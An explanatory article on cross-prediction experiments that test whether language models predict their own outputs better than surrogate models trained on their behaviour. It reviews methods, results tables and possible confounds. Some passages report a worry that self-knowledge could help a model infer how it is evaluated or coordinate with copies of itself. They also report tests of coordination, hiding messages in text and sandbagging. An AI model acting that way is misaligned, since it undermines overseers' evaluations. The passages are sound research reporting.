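# Cross-prediction: can a model trained on another model's outputs predict it as well as it predicts itself?

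## What is a cross-prediction experiment, and what can it show?

A cross-prediction experiment tests whether a language model predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of the first model's outputs. Both models get the same amount and kind of training material and are tested on the same new questions. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using information about itself that the second model cannot get from those outputs. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set out the usual form of the experiment in *Looking Inward* and reported such an advantage on short, simple tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) judges this advantage possible for certain tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

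A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that its answers become more like those in the examples. Sampling temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable continuation, and at temperature 1 it picks each continuation with the probability it computed.

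The *target model* is the model whose behaviour researchers want to predict. A *surrogate*, also called the cross-trained model or M2 in papers, is a different model that they fine-tune on the target's behaviour to predict it. The *self-trained model*, or M1, is the target after fine-tuning on records of its own behaviour. In *self-prediction*, a model predicts its own behaviour, and in *cross-prediction*, it predicts another model's.

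Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so auditors have to predict some of its behaviour, and it matters whether its outputs alone are enough for that. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long interactions involving tools or several parties are especially expensive to build. If a surrogate can predict the target's behaviour from logs as well as the target can, an auditor doesn't need the target's own account of itself, which helps when there is reason to distrust that account. If the surrogate does worse however many records it gets, the target's self-reports carry information that is hard to obtain any other way, and training models to give such reports looks more worthwhile. Binder and colleagues also see a danger in this second result,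 because a model with private knowledge of its own dispositions might work out how its developers evaluate it, or coordinate with copies of itself without exchanging messages. The predictions in the experiments have no practical use themselves, since anyone can run the prompt and see what the model does, but this also lets researchers check every answer.

### The procedure

The experimenters first run the target on a large set of prompts and record its outputs. These direct responses to the prompts are the target's *object-level behaviour*. Binder and colleagues used unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries or colours to continue, multiple-choice science questions, and small dilemmas about money and power. They chose prompts that different models tend to answer differently, and recorded the answers at temperature 0.

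Next they turn each record into a *hypothetical question*, which describes the prompt and asks about the output the target would give. The question concerns a *behaviour property*, some feature of the output that a short answer can state. A few examples from the paper, slightly shortened:

| Prompt | Target's output | Hypothetical question about the output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the" | Kingdom of Nejd | What is its second character? | i |
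| Continue the series 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Is it even or odd? | even |
| Where does the oxygen from photosynthesis come from? (options A to D) | A | Is it either B or D? | no |
| Should we raise our prices? (A: do it; B: unnecessary) | A | Is it the more wealth-seeking option? | yes |

Experimenters ask for a property of the output, such as its second character, so that the target can't succeed just by answering the prompt. If the question were "What would your output be, given this prompt?", the target could ignore the hypothetical, answer the prompt as usual, and be right every time. A surrogate that did the same would give its own answer, which is often different, so the target would score much higher without having predicted anything. When the question is about the second character, "Kingdom of Nejd" is no longer an acceptable reply, and the model has to get from there to "i". The predictor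 also may not write out any reasoning first, because the target could then write down its answer to the prompt and get the property from that.

The target might still compute its answer internally, without writing it, and then extract the property from that answer. Binder and colleagues offer this *self-simulation* hypothesis as a possible mechanism. They count it as introspection because a surrogate has no copy of the target to run.

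The researchers then fine-tune the target on hypothetical questions paired with the correct answers, and fine-tune the surrogate on the same number and mix of questions about the target. *Looking Inward* used about 30,000 examples for each model. The surrogate sees the same wording as the target, so the questions address it as "you" although the answers describe another model. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to remove any disadvantage this caused the surrogate, and say that early experiments supported this.

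Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also shifts that behaviour, so the self-trained model is no longer quite the model that produced the records. To deal with this, Binder and colleagues took the surrogate's training answers from the self-trained model and scored both predictors against that model, which if anything favours the surrogate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead held the original target fixed and fine-tuned only the predictors, one of which started as a copy of the target. They concede that this is self-explanation in a looser sense, since the trained copy describes the model it used to be, but argue that explaining the original model is more useful.

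Last, both predictors answer hypothetical questions about prompts that neither has seen. Binder and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on six others, but asked about the same properties. For example, a model might learn to give the second character of a Wikipedia completion and then be tested on the second character of an animal name. A refusal or an answer in the wrong format counts as an error. The experiment measures the *self-prediction advantage*, which is the accuracy of self-prediction minus the accuracy of cross-prediction for the same target and data.

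### Two definitions

Binder and colleagues built the experiment to test for introspection, which they define by two conditions. A model, M1, owes its knowledge of a fact to introspection when both of these hold:

1. Asked about the fact, M1 gives the right answer.
2. A second and stronger model, M2, gets the same question along with the data that M1 was trained on, and still does not come up with the fact.

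M2 may use the data for fine-tuning or read it in its prompt. The definition rules out certain sources for the fact but does not otherwise specify how M1 arrives at it. In their examples, the fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 does not qualify, because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably does not qualify either, since the developer probably put the name in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not qualify, depending on the training data. An outsider could draw the same conclusion from the data if it contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, but the report might be introspective if it contained none.

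The surrogate gets examples of the target's behaviour rather than the target's whole training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose. That assumption seems safe for the second character of an animal name, but weaker for traits that a developer may have trained in deliberately, such as caution in ethical dilemmas, because the training data could contain a good deal of information about them that a sample of A and B answers does not.

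Li and colleagues at MIT hypothesise that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. In the blog post *Introspective Interpretability* (February 2026), Li defines M1 as having privileged access to itself if its descriptions of itself fit better than M2's descriptions of M1, when M2 has equal resources for training and answering and has access to M1's inputs and outputs. To fit, a description must be accurate and must change when the behaviour changes. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction based on the amount of computation required. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same comparison between a model's own explanations and an outsider's.

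The two definitions place different limits on the outside model, M2. Binder's M2 is stronger than M1 but has only training data, whereas Li's has the same resources as M1 and can see its inputs and outputs. Li adds this access so that M1 gets no credit for running itself and reporting what anyone could have seen. Taken literally, though, the access would let M2 answer every question in the table above by running the target on the test prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave its outside predictors read-only access to the target for this reason. Li's definition is workable if M2 sees inputs and outputs for the training prompts and none for the test prompts. Privileged access then means that a model uses information about itself that an outside model with equal data and resources cannot use.

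### Two yardsticks for a score

A predictor's accuracy is hard to interpret without the *most-common-answer baseline*, which is the accuracy it would reach by always giving the target's most frequent answer to that type of question, regardless of the prompt. If the target produces an even number 80% of the time when it continues a number series, then always answering "even" scores 80%. Binder and colleagues count a self-prediction score that does not beat this baseline as a failure. The baseline needs recalculating after fine-tuning because a fine-tuned model often gives less varied answers, which can raise prediction accuracy even if the predictor has not improved.

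The other yardstick is a ceiling on accuracy, set by randomness in the target's outputs. Binder and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is therefore "a" in 70% of cases and "e" in 30%. They use the example to explain calibration, meaning agreement between predicted and actual frequencies, but the same numbers also imply a limit on accuracy. A predictor that knows these frequencies exactly and has to name one character does best by always answering "a", which is right 70% of the time. In general, if the property takes the value *k* on prompt *x* with probability *p*(*k* | *x*), the best possible expected accuracy on that prompt is the largest of these probabilities, and the ceiling for a test set is the average of those maxima over its prompts. A predictor that draws its answers at random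 in the right proportions does worse, scoring 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, in the animal example.

At temperature 0 this source of error goes away because the target outputs "cat" every time, so a perfect predictor could score 100%. Changing the temperature can also change which answer is correct. Suppose a target outputs "cat" with probability 40%, "bear" 35% and "deer" 25%. At temperature 0 the second character of its output is "a", but at temperature 1 the best guess is "e". Readers therefore need to know the temperature at which the experimenters recorded the behaviour to interpret a score.

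The ceiling on a predictor's score depends on the design of the experiment. Blandfort and Pawar measure how often a model does something, such as dropping a correct answer under pushback, and score predictions by their correlation with those rates. They use simulation to estimate the ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates. They discard cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. Sometimes the ceiling is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues study *counterfactual prediction*, which is forecasting whether a stated edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour, and they accept that some edits may have effects that no one can predict without running the edited prompt.

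### How to read the outcome

If both predictors sit at the baseline, the experiment has not tested privileged access at all, because neither has learned to predict the behaviour.

If the self-trained model scores higher, it may just be the better learner. Binder and colleagues therefore train pairs of models in both directions. For example, Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o each predict themselves and each other. If accuracy were just the predictor's skill plus the ease of predicting the target, the more skilled model would predict both targets better, so one self-prediction advantage would be positive and the other equally negative. If both advantages are positive, something about the match between predictor and target must also affect accuracy.

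But the target's advantage could come from similarity. A predictor whose habits and internal representations resemble the target's may find the target's records easier to learn from, and no model resembles the target more than the target itself. One way to check is to use a *same-base surrogate*, which starts from the same pretrained weights as the target or from those of a closely related model. The surrogate may also have had too few examples, or its fine-tuning may have gone badly. A positive advantage therefore shows only that this surrogate, with this training, did not extract from the outputs what the target could use. Further experiments are needed to show that no surrogate could.

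A tie shows that, for this kind of question and this amount of data, an outsider with the target's records forecasts its behaviour as well as the target does. It does not show that the target lacks self-knowledge. The target may know something about itself that its outputs also reveal, just as a stubborn person and everyone around him may all know that he is stubborn. Both predictors may have reached the highest score possible, or there may be almost nothing specific to the target to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliably measurable variation in a behaviour that is specific to a particular model as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. The share ranges from about 0.04 for performance across academic subjects, where models mostly find the same things hard, to about 0.97 for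 policy breaches by models acting as agents. An outsider could forecast the target's academic performance quite well from the outsider's own performance, so a tie there provides very little information, much less than a tie on policy breaches.

The amount of training also affects the result. Karvonen and colleagues got a tie in their comparison and suggest, as one possible reason, that both models must learn the target's general habits before any private signal the target has about itself can improve its predictions. Learning those habits takes few examples on a narrow task, but on a varied one both models may still be learning them when the training data run out. The experiment would then end in a tie even if the target had a private signal.

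## Did models predict themselves better than surrogates trained on their outputs?

Three of the four models that Binder and colleagues tested predicted themselves much better than surrogates predicted them. Meta's Llama beat its GPT-4o surrogate by 16.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o beat its Llama surrogate by 12.8. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four, beat its surrogate by only 0.8 points. The results came out in October 2024 and appeared with the same headline figures at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

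### Models, data and training

The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the Llama model was Llama 3.1 70B. Binder and colleagues wanted models that behave differently on the chosen prompts but otherwise have similar abilities. They could not train GPT-4 on every possible target because their computing budget was limited.

The team trained each predictor for a single pass over its roughly 30,000 examples, which limits memorisation. For Llama they used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small number of added ones. They trained the OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works. They did not tune the settings for this task, but used the defaults for Llama and a learning rate from earlier runs for the OpenAI models.

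| Kind of prompt | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to finish | Wikipedia | Stories |
| Series to continue | Countries; colours | Animals; English words |
| Dilemma with two options | Gaining wealth; gaining power | Short-term reward; self-preservation |
| Multiple-choice question | ARC (school science) | MMLU (many academic subjects) |

The held-out datasets cover new subjects but are very similar in form, so the test requires only fairly modest generalisation. The paper reports results for the even-or-odd question, but neither of its lists includes the number series that question needs, so the lists are probably incomplete.

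The behaviour properties were the first, second or third character or word of the output, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether the choice in a dilemma fits a described attitude, and whether a multiple-choice answer is one of two named options. The team recorded behaviour at temperature 0. They did not let predictors write out their reasoning, so a model had to work out both the output and its property in a single pass through the network.

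Self-prediction training changed some targets' behaviour a lot, so it mattered that the surrogates learned from the self-trained target. The paper reports that, averaged over tasks and properties, self-trained GPT-4o's predictions match its own current behaviour 50% of the time but match the original GPT-4o's behaviour only 40% of the time. GPT-4 has a similar difference (52% against 39%), while Llama scores 49% either way. A surrogate trained on the original GPT-4o's outputs would have predicted worse partly because it had learned about an outdated model.

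### The main result

These are the accuracies for GPT-4o and Llama on the held-out datasets:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama far less accurately than Llama predicted itself. The paper reports GPT-4's self-prediction accuracy as 48.6% in one place and 49.6% in another, compared with about 35% or 36% for a GPT-4o surrogate. Giving the surrogate more examples, or telling it that the questions were about another model, hardly raised its accuracy.

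The self-prediction advantage is statistically significant for all four models, but that means little for GPT-3.5, whose advantage is only 0.8 points (p = 0.002). In a different test, Binder and colleagues dismiss a one-point gain because results also vary between fine-tuning runs, and the same caution seems right here.

The team also tested new prompts from the six training datasets, where training on a model's outputs should help the surrogate most. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama still predicted themselves better than their surrogates did, but GPT-3.5 no longer did, and more capable models predicted it better than it predicted itself.

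### Can a difference in skill explain the gap?

One way to separate skill from everything else is to treat each accuracy as a sum of the predictor's skill *a*, the target's predictability *b*, and a bonus *s* that applies only when predictor and target are the same model. With L for Llama and G for GPT-4o, the four results become:

- Llama predicting Llama: *a*(L) + *b*(L) + *s* = 48.5
- GPT-4o predicting GPT-4o: *a*(G) + *b*(G) + *s* = 49.4
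- GPT-4o predicting Llama: *a*(G) + *b*(L) = 31.8
- Llama predicting GPT-4o: *a*(L) + *b*(G) = 36.6

The two self-predictions add up to 97.9 and the two cross-predictions to 68.4. Both sums contain the same four terms for skill and predictability, and the first also contains 2*s*. So

*s* = ((48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6)) / 2 = 14.75 points.

If accuracy depended only on the predictor's skill and the target's predictability, the two sums would be equal. Making GPT-4o a better predictor would raise one self-prediction score and one cross-prediction score by the same amount, so *s* would not change. Self-prediction training might also make a target's outputs more uniform and therefore easier to predict, but that would help the surrogate as much as the target, so predictability cancels too.

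The difference in skill is half the difference between the two advantages, (16.7 − 12.8) / 2, or about 2 points in Llama's favour. So Llama was, if anything, the slightly better predictor, although it is generally the weaker model.

This formula can always fit four numbers exactly, so one pair of models isn't enough to test it. The paper's grid has enough entries to repeat the calculation for three more pairs. The entries are rounded to whole percentages, so the results are approximate.

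| Pair | Self-prediction (first, second model) | Cross-prediction (of first, of second model) | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama | 50, 49 | 37, 32 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4 | 50, 52 | 42, 38 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 | 50, 38 | 32, 37 | 9.5 |
| Llama, GPT-3.5 | 49, 38 | 30, 34 | 11.5 |

The bonus is positive for every pair, but its size varies, so using a single *s* for all models is a simplification. If the two models in a pair have different bonuses, the calculation gives their average. The GPT-3.5 result could therefore mean that GPT-3.5 has a bonus that doesn't show because it is a weaker predictor overall, since GPT-4o comes out 8.5 points better. Or GPT-3.5 may have almost no bonus, with nearly all of the 9.5-point average coming from GPT-4o.

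The bonus measures how much prediction improves when the predictor matches the target. It supports the claim that something other than general skill helps the target predict itself, which could be similarity or self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues go further and take their result as evidence of introspection.

The surrogates' own behaviour gives a hint about what that something is. The grid covers nine surrogates, and the predictions of all nine match their own behaviour better than that of the model they were supposed to predict:

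| Surrogate | Trained to predict | Match with its own behaviour | Match with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama | 42% | 32% |
| Llama | GPT-4o | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 47% | 38% |

These models had seen thousands of correct answers about another model and none about themselves. They seem to have mainly learned how to turn an output into a property of that output, and then often applied this to the output they would have given themselves. This produces correct answers when a model predicts itself, but many wrong ones when it predicts another model. If so, some of the gap arises because the surrogate keeps relying on its own answers. However, fine-tuning on records of Llama may also have changed GPT-4o's own outputs to agree better with its predictions.

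### Results by property and dataset

The averages of 48.5% and 49.4% combine questions of very different difficulty. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, while a question about the first word of a sentence has thousands. After self-prediction training, accuracy on the held-out datasets was as follows:

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 63.2% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
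| Third word | 8.8% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Second character | 49.8% | 47.6% | 32.3% |
| Even or odd | 60.7% | 63.2% | 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 74.4% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Attitude in a dilemma | 86.8% | 72.7% | 62.1% |
| One of two named options | 92.3% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

After training, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss at predicting whether its output would be even or odd. It had scored 60.4% before training. The trained GPT-4o did no better at predicting the third word of its output than always guessing the most common answer, which is a failure by the paper's standard.

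Models predicted later parts of their output less accurately. GPT-4o predicted its first character 58.4% of the time, its second 49.3% and its third 38.7%. (Figures for the same property differ slightly between the paper's charts.) The drop was much steeper for words. Llama predicted its first word 67.3% of the time, its second 12.2% and its third 6.1%. Binder and colleagues suspect that later characters and words are harder for a model to simulate internally. Most of the models also failed to predict properties that depend on a whole story.

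Predicting a model's answers to multiple-choice questions doesn't require much knowledge of that model. Capable models agree on many answers because those answers are correct, so a surrogate could do well by predicting the answer it would give. Predicting the first word of a story sentence is a better test of knowledge of the target, since several openings are equally good and models differ in which they tend to use.

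The paper makes it hard to work out how much each property contributes to the overall gap. It charts self-prediction against cross-prediction for four properties (first word, second character, attitude in a dilemma, and named options) without printing the values, and it gives no accuracies for individual datasets. Binder and colleagues say the advantage holds across most datasets and properties for every model except GPT-3.5. They found no advantage when models had to predict whether the follow-up "Are you sure?" would change their answer.

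### Calibration

Binder and colleagues also tested the predictors' calibration, or how closely predicted frequencies match actual ones. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled the ordinary output and the answer to the hypothetical question 20 times each at temperature 1. They then calculated how often each value of a property, such as "a" for the second character, occurred in the outputs and how often the predictor named it. They grouped these values into bins by their frequency in the outputs and found the difference between the average actual and average predicted frequency in each bin. The average size of these differences is the mean absolute deviation, where 0 is perfect. For example, if the values in a bin occur 70% of the time but the predictor names them 50% of the time, the difference is 20 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin, so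 the score can be low even when the predicted frequencies for individual prompts are inaccurate.

The table gives the deviations for both models. In the cross-trained condition, each of the two predicts the other.

| Model and property | Untrained | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first word | 23.4 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Llama, second character | 23.0 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama, attitude in a dilemma | 24.8 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
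| Llama, named options | 14.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 6.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o, attitude in a dilemma | 45.6 | 6.9 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o, named options | 26.4 | 11.9 | 18.0 |

For the second character of Llama's response, self-training cut the deviation from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3. GPT-4o improved on all four properties with self-training. Llama's results were weaker outside the questions about words and characters. Self-training barely helped it on multiple-choice questions, and on dilemmas its calibration was slightly worse after self-training than before, and clearly worse than after cross-training.

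The good calibration is surprising because the training answers contained no frequencies. The team recorded them at temperature 0, so a prompt that produces "cat" 60% of the time and one that produces it 99% of the time would both have appeared in training as "a". Training on those answers alone would do little to make a model treat the two prompts differently. The self-trained model computes its own output probabilities whenever it processes a prompt, and Binder and colleagues suggest that it simulates this whole distribution instead of only the most likely output. The calibration is evidence that the predictions depend on something beyond the training answers. But it doesn't distinguish self-knowledge from similarity, because a different model with nearly the same output probabilities could be well calibrated for the same reason.

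Binder and colleagues also measured deviations separately for the target's most common, second most common and third most common answers for the second character. GPT-4o was far off on the most common answer, with a deviation of 22.1, compared with 4.5 and 3.8 on the other two. Llama's deviations were 12.3, 3.5 and 3.4. The paper describes both models as well calibrated for the second and third answers, but these usually have low probabilities, which leave less room for error, so the small deviations are less impressive than they look.

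### Transfer to other kinds of self-knowledge

If self-prediction training gave a model general access to facts about itself, the model should also improve on other questions about itself. Binder and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on very similar tasks but put worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without needing facts about itself.

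One test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks that measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The original GPT-4o scored 0.47, the control 0.49 and the model trained to predict itself 0.48. A prompt that reminded the models of their situation raised these scores to 0.50, 0.53 and 0.53. Self-prediction training did not improve scores on this test more than the control training did.

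The self-trained model did improve on one task in the collection, predicting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it would output. It scored 0.41, against 0.26 for both the original model and the control. Binder and colleagues point out that this task is very similar to the self-prediction training. The training did not significantly improve the model's ability to judge whether an answer would be correct or whether a bias had affected it. All three versions of GPT-4o scored between 47% and 55% on those questions.

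Binder and colleagues also tested abilities that could make a model harder to oversee. In a coordination test, copies of a model had to settle on the same answer without communicating. The self-trained model scored 0 on the reported measure, compared with −0.05 for the original GPT-4o. The team describes this as low performance, but doesn't rule out that introspection could help copies of future models coordinate. The self-trained model scored one percentage point above the control at hiding messages in ordinary text, the gain the team dismissed as insignificant. It scored below the control on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

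## Could a better-trained surrogate close the gap?

More training examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the 2024 gap, because the surrogates' accuracy had almost stopped rising before the examples ran out. A differently trained surrogate might have done better. The 2024 surrogates had to learn another model's behavior from answers of a word or less, with fine-tuning settings that nobody had chosen for the purpose, and they could not write anything before answering. An auditor who wanted the best possible forecast would avoid all three limits.

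### More examples of the same kind

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of another model's behaviour and measured its accuracy at five points:

| Training examples | GPT-4o predicting GPT-4 | GPT-4o predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.0% | 30.8% |
| 5,000 | 34.2% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 20,000 | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| 30,000 | 36.2% | 35.1% |
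| *Target predicting itself, 30,000* | *49.6%* | *48.5%* |

On Llama, the surrogate levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. On GPT-4 it improved more slowly, reaching 36.2% with 20,000 examples, and may still have been rising slightly. Its accuracy on GPT-4 rose by only 2.2 points while the data grew twentyfold, or about half a point per doubling. At that rate, the surrogate would need roughly 26 more doublings to match GPT-4, or more than a trillion examples.

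In the Llama column of the scaling analysis, GPT-4o predicts Llama correctly 35.1% of the time after training on about 30,000 examples, but the paper's main comparison reports 31.8% for the same pair and the same amount of data. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from variation between fine-tuning runs or from different test questions. With the higher figure, Llama's advantage over its surrogate falls from 16.7 points to 13.4, and the average self-prediction bonus for the Llama and GPT-4o pair falls from 14.75 points to about 13. The gap is still large, but the 3.3-point difference between two measurements of what should be the same surrogate is a reason not to rely on the gap's exact size.

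The paper gives no matching curve for self-prediction. Binder, replying to readers' comments online, reported that in earlier, unpublished runs self-prediction also levelled off above a certain amount of data. Binder suggested that the training works as elicitation: it gets a model to use representations it already has. On this reading, both predictors learn how to handle an unusual type of question from the first few thousand examples, and the surrogate then keeps applying that skill to its own answers. If so, the flat curve shows that the surrogate had stopped learning about the target, but the records may still have contained useful information about it.

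The surrogates may also have predicted less well because the records showed them only a property of each output, when the target had produced a whole word or sentence. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and a second character carries at most 4.7 bits, even if all 26 letters are equally likely. The prompts may also have been less varied than the number of examples suggests. Binder and colleagues say they chose 1,000 prompts per task for the training set. If "task" means one of the six training datasets, the 30,000 examples come from about 6,000 prompts, with several questions about each. And since the tests used other datasets, the surrogate could have learned a lot about which country Llama names next without learning which animal it names.

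### Did the word "you" mislead the surrogates?

A reader of the preprint objected that addressing the surrogates as "you" could favour self-prediction, since the word correctly refers only to the target. Binder replied that the wording might be making the surrogates' predictions worse. The team had assumed that enough examples would remove the effect, but had not tested this.

In the conference version of the paper, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with "you" replaced by "another model" in the prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy was 35.7%, up from 34.9% with the original wording, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. The change closed about 6% of the 13.7-point gap, which the team does not consider a significant improvement.

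This answers the objection fairly well for one pair of models. The paper doesn't report whether the surrogate with the new wording relied less on its own answers. That would have been useful to know, because the wording could have changed how the surrogate made its predictions without making them more accurate.

### Fine-tuning settings and written reasoning

Binder and colleagues trained the OpenAI models on batches of 20 examples and Llama on batches of 16. A single pass through about 30,000 examples therefore updated the weights roughly 1,500 times for the OpenAI models and 1,900 times for Llama. Llama's low-rank adapters had rank 32, which restricts how far training can change each layer. They leave the effect of other settings to future work.

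Training pairs of models in both directions is meant to guard against a bad choice of settings. It can reveal settings that happen to suit one model better than the other, but not settings that suit self-prediction in general better than cross-prediction. There is some reason to expect the second kind. A model learning to predict itself may only have to connect answers it already computes to a new kind of question. A surrogate also has to learn another model's preferences among animals, sentence openings and courses of action, which probably takes a larger change to its weights. One light pass over the data could therefore be enough for self-prediction but far too little for cross-prediction.

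Researchers could easily check this by training each surrogate with several learning rates, adapter sizes and numbers of passes, then choosing the version that does best on held-out records. They would need to tune the self-trained model the same way. If the surrogate gained ten points and the target gained none, most of the 2024 result would be due to how the models were trained.

The ban on written reasoning makes sense for the target, but it also stops the surrogate from writing out its prediction of Llama's answer and then finding the second character. The target produces its own answer whenever it responds to a prompt normally, while the surrogate has to predict another model's answer and extract the property in a single pass.

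Extracting the property seems to be hard in itself. According to Binder, models do much better when they only have to reproduce their own output, and GPT-3.5 can reproduce its behaviour fairly well but has trouble extracting a property from it. A surrogate could likewise predict Llama's output fairly well and still get the second character wrong.

Whether the ban on written notes is fair to the surrogate depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to compare what two models can do in a single pass, both should follow the same rule. But Binder and colleagues define introspective facts as facts that nobody can derive from the training data, and a fact is still derivable if the surrogate needs written notes to derive it. They also note that a surrogate's failure is informative but doesn't prove that the fact is underivable.

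### A surrogate that imitates the target

An outsider could avoid most of these handicaps by learning to produce the target's outputs instead of answering questions about them:

1. Record the target's full outputs on a large set of prompts.
2. Fine-tune the surrogate to give those outputs when it receives those prompts.
3. Run the surrogate on a new prompt.
4. Read the property off the text it produces, with a few lines of code or by looking up which option it chose.

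The surrogate then learns from everything the target wrote. It never has to answer a question about "you" or extract the property internally.

How good would the imitation need to be? Let *a* be the probability that the imitator gives the same output as the target, and *c* the probability that a different output happens to have the same property. The imitator's accuracy is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

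Llama predicted the second character of its own output 47.6% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that two different outputs share a second character 15% of the time (*c* = 0.15). An imitator would then match Llama's score if it gave exactly Llama's output on about 38% of prompts. The requirement is higher for the two-option dilemmas, because the wrong option always gives the wrong property (*c* = 0). The imitator would have to make Llama's choice 72.7% of the time to equal Llama's accuracy there.

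No published study appears to compare an imitator of this kind with self-prediction on the same questions, which is the most obvious missing experiment. The target would still have to predict without writing anything out first, since otherwise it could write its response to the prompt, read off the answer and score almost 100% (not quite 100% because, as Binder points out, OpenAI's models are not perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0). If the imitator predicted the target as well as the target predicts itself, an auditor would not need the target's self-predictions on those questions, even if the target makes them by simulating itself. If a well-tuned imitator did as badly as the 2024 surrogates, poor training would become a much less plausible explanation of the gap.

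In some 2026 experiments, outside models predicted a target's behaviour at least as well as the target did, though on other tasks and by other methods. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a new evaluation. They gave the same records to an outside model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without fine-tuning it. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the useful information is in the record. That seems right for this setting, although Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading behavioural statistics than some of the other models, and none of the correlations is high.

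*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Alibaba's Qwen explain each other's behaviour. It found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and suggests that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each other's reactions to edited prompts, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

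However, a more capable model doesn't always predict a target model as well as the target predicts itself, as GPT-4o's poor predictions of Llama showed. Li and colleagues likewise report that target models explained their own internal computations better than other models did, including more capable ones.

### How closely can one model copy another?

*Distillation*, which means training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", gives some idea of what an imitator could achieve. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity, or how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, mainly in image classifiers. The students often remained surprisingly far from their teachers, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly, and the study identifies difficulties in optimisation as a key reason. So a failed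 imitation doesn't show that the teacher's outputs lacked the necessary information, and training a better surrogate may be hard.

Language models have a similar problem with unfamiliar prompts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's outputs. The smaller models picked up ChatGPT's style but came little closer to matching its abilities on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. This matters for designs like the 2024 one, which train a surrogate on some datasets and test it on others. Learning the target's style may be enough to predict the first word of a story it writes, but probably not which multiple-choice questions it gets wrong.

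*Speculative decoding*, a technique for speeding up a large model, makes word-by-word agreement easier to measure. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them and keeps those it accepts. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, show that the chance of accepting a guess is the overlap between the two models' probabilities. This overlap is the sum, over all tokens *t*, of the smaller of *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*), the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to *t*. With Google's T5-small as the draft for the far larger T5-XXL, the large model accepted about 75% of guesses in translation and 65% in summarisation at temperature 0, and 62% and 53% at temperature 1.

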